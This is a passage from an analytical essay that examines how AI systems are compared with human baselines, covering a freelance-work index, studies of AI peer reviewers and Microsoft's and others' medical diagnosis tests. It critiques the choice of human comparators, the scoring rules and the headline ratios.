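*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to freelance work in general. AI agents receive real projects that people have been paid to do, and an agent's score is the share of projects on which judges consider its work at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at a high effort setting, and that Claude Opus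 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21%.

That is a large improvement in 13 months. But to score 100%, an agent would have to match or beat the original freelancer on every project, which even a second freelancer wouldn't manage, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI is 41.3% of the way to human performance.

Suppose that two equally good freelancers do the same projects, and that judges consider their work equally good in a share q of cases. Each freelancer then does better than the other in (1 − q)/2 of the cases, so the second is at least as good as the first in

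(1 − q)/2 + q = (1 + q)/2

The second freelancer scores 50% if there are no ties and 60% if 20% of projects are ties. An equally good AI agent would get the same score. The real human figure could be lower, because paid projects exclude freelancers who missed the deadline or delivered something unusable. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of the code that their own projects had already merged, so work that once satisfied a client might not satisfy a new judge.

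Researchers could measure the human score by hiring a second freelancer for a sample of the projects and giving the results to the same judges. If an agent matched that score, the two still might not be equally safe to hire. The agent could reach 50% by doing excellent work on half the projects and handing in unusable files on the rest, while the freelancer's weaker jobs might be only slightly worse than the original.

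## Peer review, with the best and the worst human reviewer of each paper

The Remote Labor Index lacks a human score because only one freelancer did each project. In peer review, a scientific journal sends a manuscript to a few experts, who each report on its faults to help the editor decide whether to publish it and help the authors improve it. Researchers can therefore compare an AI reviewer with the best, the worst or a typical human reviewer of the same paper. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used the best and the worst.

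### How 45 scientists rated the criticisms

Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers. The papers came from Nature and its sister journals, 73 of them from Nature Communications. The criticisms came from the first-round reports of up to three human reviewers per paper and from three AI models of late 2025: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each model worked as an agent and reviewed the same version of the manuscript as the human reviewers. It could open the supplementary files, run any code the authors had submitted and search the web, except for the sites that host the published papers and their reviews.

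The scientists answered up to three questions about each point. They first decided whether it was correct and clearly stated, and even slight doubt counted as "not correct". They then rated correct points as significant, marginally significant (a typo, for example) or not significant. If a point was at least marginally significant, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. A point is "fully positive" if it is correct, has the highest significance rating and has enough evidence.

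After rating the points, each scientist named the paper's best and worst human reviewers and marked which AI reviews were at least as good as each one's review. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2, the strongest of the three models. The number of fully positive points per review is a rough average calculated from the study's totals and its 109 completed rating sheets.

| | GPT-5.2 | Top-rated human | Lowest-rated human |
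|---|---|---|---|
| Correct points | 86.2% | 92.3% | 79.1% |
| Mean significance of correct points (0 to 2) | 1.61 | 1.39 | 1.30 |
| Sufficient evidence, among points that got this far | 97.1% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| Fully positive points | 60.0% | 48.2% | 36.2% |
| Fully positive points per review | 2.4 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 at least as good overall | – | 48.6% | 73.4% |

The results can be cited for or against the claim that AI has overtaken the best human reviewers. GPT-5.2 had a higher fully positive rate than the top-rated reviewer, 60.0% against 48.2%. But 13.8% of its points were wrong or unclear, nearly twice the top-rated reviewer's 7.7%, and the top-rated reviewer gave the authors about twice as many fully positive points. The comparison with the lowest-rated reviewer can also support either side. GPT-5.2's fully positive rate was 24 percentage points higher, but in about a quarter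 of their overall judgments the scientists considered its review worse than the worst human one.

The abstract leads with the first of these comparisons. It adds that all three AI reviewers exceed the lowest-rated human "across every dimension", which the detailed results don't quite support. Gemini 3.0 Pro was slightly behind that reviewer on evidence, and all three models' leads on correctness could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues also treat the overall judgments as confirming the fully positive rates. Both measures place GPT-5.2 first among the models, but only one places it above the top-rated human.

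A better standard for the overall judgments is how one more human reviewer would have done. If a paper has three reviewers and a fourth is drawn from the same pool, the fourth has a 25% chance of being the best and a 75% chance of not being the worst. GPT-5.2 matched the best reviewer 48.6% of the time, far more often than an extra human probably would have. It avoided falling below the worst reviewer 73.4% of the time, about as often as an extra human probably would have. Gemini 3.0 Pro, at 30.3% and 59.6%, fell below the worst more often. The 25% and 75% figures are approximate, because ties raise both of them and some papers had fewer than three reviewers.

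### Choosing the best and worst afterwards

The scientists chose the top-rated reviewer after reading and rating all the reports, whereas an editor has to invite reviewers before seeing what they write. Picking the best of several reviewers also rewards luck. If a scientist happened to rate one reviewer's points generously, that reviewer was more likely to be rated highest, and the generous ratings stayed in the score. In the same way, picking the worst pushes the lowest-rated reviewer's score down. Comparing AI with the top-rated reviewer therefore understates how well it does against an ordinary reviewer, and comparing it with the lowest-rated reviewer overstates it.

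For the 27 papers that had two raters, a cleaner test could use one rater's choice of the best reviewer and the other rater's scores for that reviewer.

The study also gives a rough figure for ordinary reviewers, with nobody selected as best or worst. On the 53 papers with three human and three AI reviews, the three people together made 25.8 points per paper, of which 11.2 (43%) were fully positive. The three AI models together made 12.7 points, of which 7.5 (59%) were fully positive. People produced more useful criticism in total, although a larger share of the AI models' points was fully positive.

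All 82 papers had been published, so the study also can't show how well AI recognises a paper that should be rejected. Some appeared as early as 2020, so the models may have learned from the published versions, or even the published reviews, during training, and blocking websites doesn't remove that knowledge.

The rating sheets labelled which reviews came from AI, which could have biased the raters in either direction. The raters also often disagreed about significance, the rating on which AI had its clearest advantage. When two scientists rated the same correct point on the three-level scale, they agreed 59.9% of the time.

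### Five points against nearly nine

The researchers limited each AI review to five points, while the human reviews averaged 8.8. They call this "a stricter bar for AI". The limit does put the AI at a disadvantage when useful points are counted, since it can never make more than five, but it probably raises the share of its points that are useful, because the AI can leave out its weakest ones.

A human reviewer who raises five serious problems and lists five typos gets a fully positive rate of 50%. Deleting the typos would raise it to 100% without making the review more useful. The AI models had instructions to report only significant issues, to put the most important first, and to submit fewer than five points, or none, if the paper didn't warrant more. They were also warned that experts would check their claims. The human reviewers were writing for editors and authors, and had no reason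 to think that mentioning a typo would count against them.

Kim and colleagues later raised the limit from five points to 15 with a newer model, GPT-5.4. The model made 7.4 points per paper instead of 3.6, and the share of fully positive points rose slightly, from 93.8% to 95.5%. This suggests that a strict limit isn't necessary for a high rate. But an AI system graded the points in this test, and it seems to have been much more generous than the scientists. On nearly the same set of papers, it gave GPT-5.2 a fully positive rate of 88.9%, compared with 60.0% from the scientists. A more direct test would be to have human reviewers mark their five most important points and compare only those with the AI's.

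Removing the limit can bias a different measure in AI's favour. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) measured the share of weaknesses noted by human reviewers that also appeared in another review. On 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, GPT-5 covered 52% of these weaknesses and an additional human reviewer covered 27%. But GPT-5's reviews averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for human reviews. Across the whole study, GPT-5's reviews contained a median of 36 separate concerns, compared with 11 in human reviews. When Fichtl and colleagues compared equal numbers of concerns, GPT-5 did about as well as a human reviewer.

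Scoring reviews by the share of their points that are good favours short reviews, and scoring them by coverage favours long ones. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both problems by limiting each AI review to 15 points, close to the 10 to 12 that the human lists typically had. Four versions of a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent reviewed 72 data-analysis projects from a graduate statistics course. Each agent's review of a project was compared with one human list, which combined the reviews of about five students with the instructor's comments.

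The agents found 32% to 36% of the problems on the human lists. The version without special instructions also raised six or seven major points per project that no person had made. Some were about code that ran without an error message but calculated the wrong thing, such as an analysis that used simulated data instead of the real data. People more often noticed that a conclusion didn't follow from the results or that a figure was hard to read. The overlap is weak evidence of which side was better, since a point that only the AI raised could be a discovery or a mistake.

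The scientists' comments in Kim and colleagues' study show a similar division, and anyone who wants a single example could find one for either side. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis, although researchers at CERN normally keep that information internal. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that an air-pollution study hadn't corrected a known bias, when the manuscript devoted an equation and several lines to the correction. On another paper, GPT-5.2 compared the submitted code with the text and found an ambiguity in the main equation that no other reviewer had caught. The scientist who rated this review was impressed, and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes too long.

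### When reviewers make the same points

Journals use several reviewers partly so that one can catch flaws another misses. This works less well if reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, just as repeated runs of an AI system add little when they all fail on the same tasks.

To measure how much reviewers overlap, Kim and colleagues paired every point in one review with every point in another review of the same paper. Two points matched if they made the same criticism of the same part of the paper. The share of pairs that matched was 21% between two different AI models and 3% between two people.

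The difference is real but partly reflects the length of the reviews. Suppose that two reviewers each make m points and share a fraction c of them, with each shared point matching exactly one point on the other side. There are cm matches among m² pairs, so the share of matching pairs is

cm / m² = c / m

About a quarter of one human reviewer's points also appeared in another's review. With 8.8 points per review, that means about 3% of the possible pairs of points matched, close to the reported figure. If two AI models making 4.2 points each also shared a quarter of them, 6% of their pairs would match. Adjusting for review length therefore reduces the AI models' overlap from six or seven times the human level to about three and a half times. The instruction to report only the most important problems may also have led the models to the same ones. An AI system judged the matches, and the researchers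 had checked its accuracy on pairs involving AI reviews but not on pairs from two human reviews.

An AI reviewer and a human reviewer overlapped about as little as two people did. No person had raised 26% of the AI models' points, and the scientists rated 82% of those as correct. Kim and colleagues used the ratings to simulate mixed panels of three reviewers:

| Panel | Points per paper | Fully positive | Fully positive and raised by only one reviewer |
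|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people | 25.8 | 11.2 | 3.9 |
| 2 people, 1 AI | 21.4 | 9.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 person, 2 AI | 17.1 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| 3 AI | 12.7 | 7.5 | 1.8 |

Replacing one person with an AI model left the figure in the last column unchanged and gave the authors fewer weak points to read. Replacing all three people cut that figure by more than half. The figure is a harsh measure of an AI panel because it doesn't count a serious flaw that all three models notice, even though the authors hear about it. The limit of five points also lowers the AI panel's totals. The simulation is therefore better evidence for using one AI reviewer alongside people than for how much an all-AI panel would lose.

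Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, also found that AI reviews resemble each other more than human reviews do, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the set-up. They measured the similarity between reviews of different papers, with identical texts scoring 1. Human reviews of ICLR papers scored 0.470 on average, and reviews that GPT-5.1 wrote from one fixed prompt scored 0.646. The difference was much smaller among reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, where those that a detection program classified as fully AI-generated scored 0.486 and the rest scored 0.467. Reviewers who use AI presumably choose different models and prompts, which would make their reviews more varied than those from one prompt used 60 times.

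### Predicting which papers get accepted

The detection program classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews submitted to ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated, which allowed Baumann and colleagues to compare how well human and AI scores predicted the conference's decisions. Their measure was the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting half:

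AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀)

where S₁ is the accepted paper's score and S₀ the rejected paper's. Scores that have nothing to do with the decision give 0.5, and scores that separate the two groups perfectly give 1.

| Papers | Human scores | AI scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one review of each kind (8,015) | 0.822 | 0.710 | 0.884 |
| At least two reviews of each kind (1,850) | 0.798 | 0.751 | 0.879 |

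The first row makes people look much better, but it compares unequal numbers of reviews. A paper had 3.9 reviews on average and only about a fifth of all reviews came from AI, so most of these papers probably had one AI score and two or three human scores. Individual scores are very noisy. The scores of two human reviewers of the same paper had a correlation r of only 0.18. Under a simple model in which each score combines a shared opinion with independent noise, the average of n scores has this correlation with the shared opinion:

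√(nr / (1 + (n − 1)r))

For r = 0.18, this gives 0.42 for one reviewer and 0.63 for the average of three. In the second row, where both sides average at least two scores, the gap shrinks from 0.112 to 0.047. Human scores still predict the decisions better, and the remaining gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The conference's decisions aren't a neutral standard, so even the second row doesn't show that people judged the papers better. The senior researchers who made the decisions had read the reviews, so a score can predict a decision by influencing it. This also explains why all the scores together predict best. Human reviewers may also have influenced the decision by arguing for their view in the discussion beforehand. The detection program examined the text of the reviews, not the scores, so someone who had AI write a review may still have chosen the score.

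Two experiments at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, show how much decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014, two committees separately judged the same 166 papers. According to *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024), both accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about the other 43. Each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

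In 2021, NeurIPS repeated the experiment with a random 10% of submissions, after the conference had grown more than fivefold. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of papers, down slightly from 26% in 2014. The organisers' published figures imply that a second committee would have rejected 50.6% of the accepted papers and accepted 14.9% of the rejected ones.

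These results show that simple agreement with human decisions can't be used to test an AI reviewer. In 2014 the second committee agreed with the first on 123 of the 166 papers, and a program that rejected every paper would have agreed with the first committee on the same number.

They also suggest how high an AUC an independent reviewer could reach. In 2021, the second committee agreed with the first on 49.4% of the papers the first accepted and 85.1% of those it rejected. Using the second committee's yes-or-no decisions to predict the first's therefore gives an AUC of about 0.67, the average of the two rates. A graded score contains more information than a yes or no, and if the committees' opinions followed bell curves, one from the second committee would reach a little under 0.8. The 0.751 for papers with at least two AI reviews isn't far below that. The human scores reach 0.798, but they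 come from people who took part in the decision. ICLR may differ from NeurIPS, but *The Review Lottery* (2026), which simulates pairs of committees from ICLR's own reviews, finds about the same level of disagreement for 2021.

AI reviews written after the decisions cannot have influenced them. Fichtl and colleagues generated such reviews for the 50 ICLR papers in their sample. GPT-5 scored accepted papers 0.87 points higher than rejected ones on average, while the human reviewers' average scores differed by 1.53 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, these differences and the spread of the scores correspond to AUCs of about 0.75 for GPT-5 and 0.87 for the human average. The comparison is still between one AI review and an average of almost four human reviews, which had informed the decision. Two other models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3, gave accepted and rejected papers almost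 the same scores, so conclusions about AI reviewers depend on the model.

All three models gave scores that were too high. GPT-5's mean score was 6.8, compared with 4.3 for people. The high scores don't affect an AUC, which depends only on the order of the papers, but they would matter to a conference that accepted every paper above a fixed score.

Decisions are also an uncertain guide to the quality of research. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, estimated that half of the variation in the 2014 reviewers' quality scores was subjective. Seven years later, the accepted papers' scores had no correlation with their citation counts, although there was a correlation among the rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere. Citations partly measure fashion, but an AI reviewer still shouldn't have to reproduce these decisions exactly.

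Baumann and colleagues also object that authors can manipulate AI scores. They had AI models rewrite 60 papers, for about $0.25 each, without any new experiments. AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. The increase is worrying because some rewritten papers contained invented results. But no human reviewers scored the rewritten papers, and people may also be susceptible to confident prose and invented experiments. An appendix to the paper contains GPT-5.1's review of an earlier version, which includes a question about this.

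### What authors and reviewers thought

The AAAI conference tried AI reviewing at full scale for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI system wrote one clearly labelled review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper. These reviews supplemented the human ones and gave no score or recommendation. Authors and committee members then filled in 5,834 questionnaires, each about one human or AI review, with answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

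The AI reviews got better ratings on six of nine criteria. Their largest leads were in finding technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points that people hadn't considered (0.61). On the other three, respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and make unhelpful suggestions (0.11). 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% didn't.

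As with Kim and colleagues' table, people on either side of the argument can find a result to quote. Among committee members, 46.6% said the AI review had found problems that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it had missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

Different mixes of people judged the human and AI reviews. Authors filled in 65% of the questionnaires about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. An author whose paper has just been rejected may resent the people who recommended rejection, whereas the AI review made no recommendation. Authors did prefer the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Participation was also voluntary, so people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to respond.

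A blind assessment would remove the effect of the labels. In NeurIPS's *AI reviewing experiment*, area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee a group of papers, rate reviews without knowing how the reviewers worked. According to Baumann and colleagues, the conference randomly assigns reviewers to work without AI, with a language model they can use as they like, or with more structured AI help. The experiment can test whether AI help improves people's reviews, but it doesn't include reviews written by AI alone.

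## Medical diagnosis, one AI system against differently equipped physicians

The peer review study compared the same AI reviews with different human reviewers. Microsoft's tests of a diagnostic system also varied the human side, by letting only some physicians look things up. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, June 2025) announced that the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) solved difficult cases at more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. In an October 2026 paper in *Science*, the system's score ranged from 1.7 times to nearly four times the physicians' score, depending on the cases and on what the physicians could consult.

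### A case revealed in steps

Many medical tests for AI present a complete case and a list of possible answers. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, wanted a test closer to a physician's work, which includes finding the right information. They used 304 consecutive teaching cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025.

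Each case starts with a two- or three-sentence description of a patient. One case describes a 52-year-old man in an Argentine hospital with a fever, failing lungs and cloudy areas on his scans. The physician or AI system can then ask about the patient's history and physical examination, order tests, or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

A language model called the gatekeeper answers the questions. It has the whole case file but reveals a finding only when asked a question or given a test order that would have uncovered it, and it refuses vague requests. If someone orders a test that the original physicians never did, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result. In early trials it answered "Not Available" instead, from which people could infer that they were on the wrong track. Physicians checked 508 of the gatekeeper's responses and had doubts about eight, none of which gave away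 the diagnosis.

The invented results may still fit the final diagnosis more neatly than real ones would, because the gatekeeper has access to that diagnosis. In a transcript that Nori and colleagues published, MAI-DxO's leading diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder. It ordered a blood test, the gatekeeper invented a normal result, and IgG4-related disease dropped from first place to third. The physicians got invented results too, so this probably affects the absolute scores more than the comparison, though it could favour whichever side orders more tests.

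Another model, the judge, grades the final diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of four or five counts as correct, because treatment would be largely the same as for the published diagnosis. The judge ran on OpenAI's o3, which also powered the best version of MAI-DxO, so it could have favoured answers like its own. To check, physicians graded 112 of the diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from people. They disagreed with the judge on five and thought it had been too strict on four of those. So few errors can't explain a gap of 60 percentage points.

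### Twenty-one generalists without references

The human baseline came from 21 physicians in the United States and the United Kingdom, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They typed their questions to the same gatekeeper and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. The researchers set no time limit but asked them to complete as many cases as they could. On average the physicians got 19.9% right, and the best of them got 41%.

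The physicians could not use search engines, language models or other online sources. Nori and colleagues had good reason to ban these, because the cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer or an AI-written summary. But the ban also removed aids that physicians normally have, such as the care guidelines built into many electronic record systems. A language model loses much less under such a ban because it has already learned from a great deal of medical text.

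The two sides also saw different sets of cases. MAI-DxO attempted all 304, while the physicians worked on cases from the 56 most recent, which the researchers had kept aside until the system's design was final. Each physician completed 36 on average, for a total of 764 diagnoses. The standard version of MAI-DxO scored 81.9% on all 304 cases and 83.9% on the 56, so its lead was slightly larger on the set the physicians saw. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so the AI is unlikely to have memorised them.

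MAI-DxO could also send up to five questions or three test orders at once, whereas the physicians made one request at a time. When Nori and colleagues reran the 56 cases with the AI held to the same limit as the physicians, its accuracy stayed at 83.9% and its tests cost less.

The AI scored twice as high as even the best physician, whose 41% reflects some luck as well as skill. If all 21 physicians had the same underlying success rate of 19.9% and each did 36 cases, the best would score about 32% on average by chance. Since 41% is higher than that, the physicians probably did differ in skill, unless the top scorer completed far fewer cases than the others.

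### The most accurate version and the cheapest

In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one looks for cheaper options, and one checks that the requests are valid. The system can also run several of these panels in parallel and use another panel to choose among their answers. Nori and colleagues estimated the cost of each diagnosis using American hospital prices for the tests, plus $300 per visit.

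| Who or what made the diagnosis | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (56 cases) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, standard version | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

King and Nori's announcement reported that MAI-DxO scored up to 85% and reached the right diagnosis more cost-effectively than physicians. The version that scored 85% cost 2.4 times as much per case as the physicians did, and the version that cost less than the physicians scored 79.9%. A reader of the announcement could easily conclude that the same version had both the 85% score and the lower cost.

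The cost-effectiveness claim is still defensible. Dividing the cost per case by the share of correct diagnoses gives about $8,400 per correct diagnosis for the most accurate version and about $14,900 for the physicians. However, this calculation counts a wrong diagnosis as merely worthless, when it can lead to harmful treatment.

Most of the AI's lead over the physicians came from the underlying model. With a short, simple prompt and no simulated panel of doctors, o3 scored 78.6%. Adding the panel raised the score by between one and seven points, but it made a bigger difference to cost. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser first and solved the case for $795. The researchers picked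 this example, but the averages in the table also show higher accuracy and lower costs with the panel.

*Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), which draws on interviews by the news site TechCrunch, describes a similar pattern in the 2026 study. GPT-5 alone scored 78.9% on the journal's cases at about $8,400 per case. MAI-DxO raised its accuracy by about four points and cut the cost by about $3,000. On emergency cases, MAI-DxO made little difference to accuracy or cost.

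The benefit of MAI-DxO varied widely between models. On the journal's cases, GPT-5.5's score rose from 72% to almost 87%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 46.4% to almost 69%. Microsoft replied that gains shrink as models approach the maximum score, and that the system is meant to lower costs as well as improve accuracy. Shrinking gains don't fully explain the emergency cases, where GPT-5.5 had some room to improve but scored about 85% with or without MAI-DxO.

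### From four times as accurate to 1.7 times

The 2026 paper added physicians who could use textbooks and the internet, as well as a set of more typical cases from emergency departments. The table shows the new scores, from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), after those from 2025.

| Comparison | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Ratio | Gap in points |
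|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, no references, 2025 | 79.9% | 19.9% | 4.0 | 60 |
| Journal cases, no references, 2026 | 83% | 22% | 3.8 | 61 |
| Journal cases, with references, 2026 | 83% | 36% | 2.3 | 47 |
| Emergency cases, 2026 | 80% | 47% | 1.7 | 33 |

The AI's score hardly changes from row to row. The ratio falls almost entirely because the physicians did better with references, and better still on ordinary emergencies. Anyone who reports only the first row is comparing an AI system in its usual state with physicians who lack their usual tools, on cases unlike most they treat.

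News reports on the paper led with different ratios. The Korean report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) opened by saying the system was up to 3.7 times as accurate as doctors, although it gave the other ratios further down. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) opened with "more than twice as accurate". Both figures are correct, but the second comes from a comparison with physicians more like those a patient would meet.

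Some physicians with references may also have found the published case, or read an AI-written summary in their search results. If so, 36% is too high as a measure of their medical skill. The 22% figure is more likely to be too low as a guide to normal practice. A physician with a textbook but no way to find the published case would probably score between the two.

Ratios of success rates can also exaggerate the change between rows, because the human score limits how high they can go. A perfect system would be five times as accurate as physicians who get 19.9% right, but only 2.1 times as accurate as physicians who get 47% right, so the ratio would have fallen a good deal even if the AI had solved every case. Error ratios don't have this ceiling. In 2025 the physicians were wrong four times as often as MAI-DxO. In 2026 they were wrong 3.8 times as often on the journal's cases when they had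 references, and 2.7 times as often on the emergency cases. The AI's lead therefore shrinks on every measure, but the error ratio falls less than the ratio of success rates, which drops from 4 to 1.7.

### Difficult cases and absent specialists

The journal selects cases because they are difficult and instructive, so a physician's score of 20% on them doesn't measure ordinary competence. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that none of their patients was healthy or had a harmless condition. The test therefore couldn't measure false positives, meaning diagnoses of diseases that patients don't have.

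False positives matter most for rare diseases. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a system recognises it in 90% of those who have it but also diagnoses it in 2% of those who don't. Among 1,000 patients, it would make about one correct diagnosis of the disease and 20 false ones. A system like this could do very well on the journal's cases and still lead to many needless biopsies.

The emergency cases partly answer this objection, since they are closer to what physicians usually see and the AI still led by 33 points. But Lapid reports that the cases came from a database of emergency room admissions, so this set may also leave out people who went home with nothing seriously wrong.

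The choice of physicians also favoured the AI. In practice, a primary care physician who suspected a rare cancer would refer the patient to a specialist, and a team might discuss the case. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 study included specialists or teams. Nori and colleagues reply that it is unrealistic to expect any single doctor to solve the full range of these cases, because medicine is too large for one person to master. They suggest that the AI combines a generalist's breadth with a specialist's depth, and they ask whether to compare it with one physician or a whole hospital team.

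Whether the study's physicians are a fair baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft's health unit, told TechCrunch that the biggest problem in health care is the growing gap between the demand for medical expertise and the supply. For a rural clinic with one generalist and no specialist nearby, the physicians are a reasonable baseline, provided they have references. Microsoft also has a larger ambition, "medical superintelligence". According to Сизов, the company defines this as outperforming the strongest health systems led by people, and its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called the 2026 result a step towards it. The physicians are too weak a baseline for that goal, because such a health system would have had specialists working on these cases.

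The 2025 data could have supported a modest test of teamwork. Physicians made 764 diagnoses of 56 cases, an average of nearly 14 per case. Comparing the most common diagnosis for each case with the correct one would show how much accuracy the physicians lost by working alone. Pooling their answers wouldn't replace a team with the right specialist, because 14 generalists may all be unfamiliar with the same disease.

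### From a gatekeeper to real patients

King told Reuters that AI had become very good at multiple-choice exams but that these were unrealistic. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," he said. Microsoft's test is harder than such exams, but it also starts with a short summary, and the gatekeeper answers in clinical language. A real patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand a question or be too ill to talk. The physicians in the test also couldn't see or examine anyone.

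Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will get their normal care, and those who agree will also talk to MAI-DxO. The researchers will compare its recommendations with those of the physicians. King said the technology was ready for this kind of evaluation and expected the study to be the largest of its type. 박 reports that the study has begun, while EconoTimes describes it as planned and gives no start date.

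This study will replace the gatekeeper with real people, and its patients will presumably include many with minor complaints. That could give the first estimate of how often MAI-DxO diagnoses serious illness in patients who don't have it. The study won't show whether the AI helps patients recover, because the physicians will treat them as usual whatever it recommends. The researchers will also need a way to decide which diagnosis was right when the AI and the physicians disagree, such as following patients until their diagnosis is clear. If they used the physicians' diagnosis as the correct answer, the AI could never score higher than the physicians.

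### o1 and real emergency records

In another Science study, from April 2026, Peter Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 on several kinds of medical reasoning. This study did use real emergency patients, but only through their records. Angelo (2026), in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*, identifies the model as o1-preview, which dates from 2024, so the results more likely understate current AI's performance than overstate it.

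epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises the results. For 76 emergency patients, o1 and attending physicians (fully qualified doctors) gave their diagnoses at several stages of care. Other physicians graded the answers without knowing which came from the AI. At triage, when staff first decide how urgent a case is, o1 was right or nearly right for 67.1% of patients, against 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians.

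In whole patients, that is 51 for o1 and 38 to 42 for the physicians. The lead over the best human result is nine patients, so it is much less certain than the gaps in Microsoft's study. The AI did at least as well as the physicians at every stage, but its lead was largest at triage, where the least information was available. Headlines that quote the triage figure therefore use the stage that favours AI most. The figure is also of practical interest because a quick second opinion could be especially useful at triage.

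Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, thought the AI would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital, according to NPR's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). His colleague Arjun Manrai said that nobody involved believed the findings supported replacing doctors, whatever some companies might claim. The study shows that a model can give a good second opinion from the text in a patient's record, but not whether physicians would make better decisions after reading that opinion.

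The same paper shows how much a score depends on what counts as a correct answer. Across 143 of the journal's teaching cases, o1 put the right diagnosis first on its list in 52% and somewhere on the list in 78.3%. The same lists score 97.9% if near misses count. None of these figures is comparable with MAI-DxO's 83%, because o1 received the case information at the start and could list several possibilities, while MAI-DxO had to find the information and commit to one answer.

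The gap was largest on questions about how to manage a patient's care. o1 had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources and 41% for physicians using the older model GPT-4. The 41% doesn't show how physicians would have done with o1's help, so the small improvement over 34% doesn't establish that they ignore good advice from AI.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

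Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, directly measured how much an AI system helps the people who use it. They described medical situations to 1,298 people in the UK and asked what condition might be causing each one and what to do about it, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home.

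| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question. The models performed much better on their own than when people used them. In the conversations, participants often left out important details, and the models' replies mixed good suggestions with bad ones, which people without medical training found hard to tell apart.

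The 94.9% figure measures what the models can do when someone has already written down the relevant facts. The figure of under 34.5% better indicates what happens when an untrained person asks for help. Without the control group, a reader couldn't tell whether 34.5% was better or worse than people manage without a chatbot.

This study used models from 2024 and participants who imagined their symptoms. A newer system that asks more questions might get the missing details out of people. MAI-DxO asks questions, but so far a gatekeeper with the complete case file has answered them. In the Boston study, patients will answer the questions, and they may not know which of their symptoms matter.

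## Exams, creativity tests and puzzles, where "human level" depends on the people chosen

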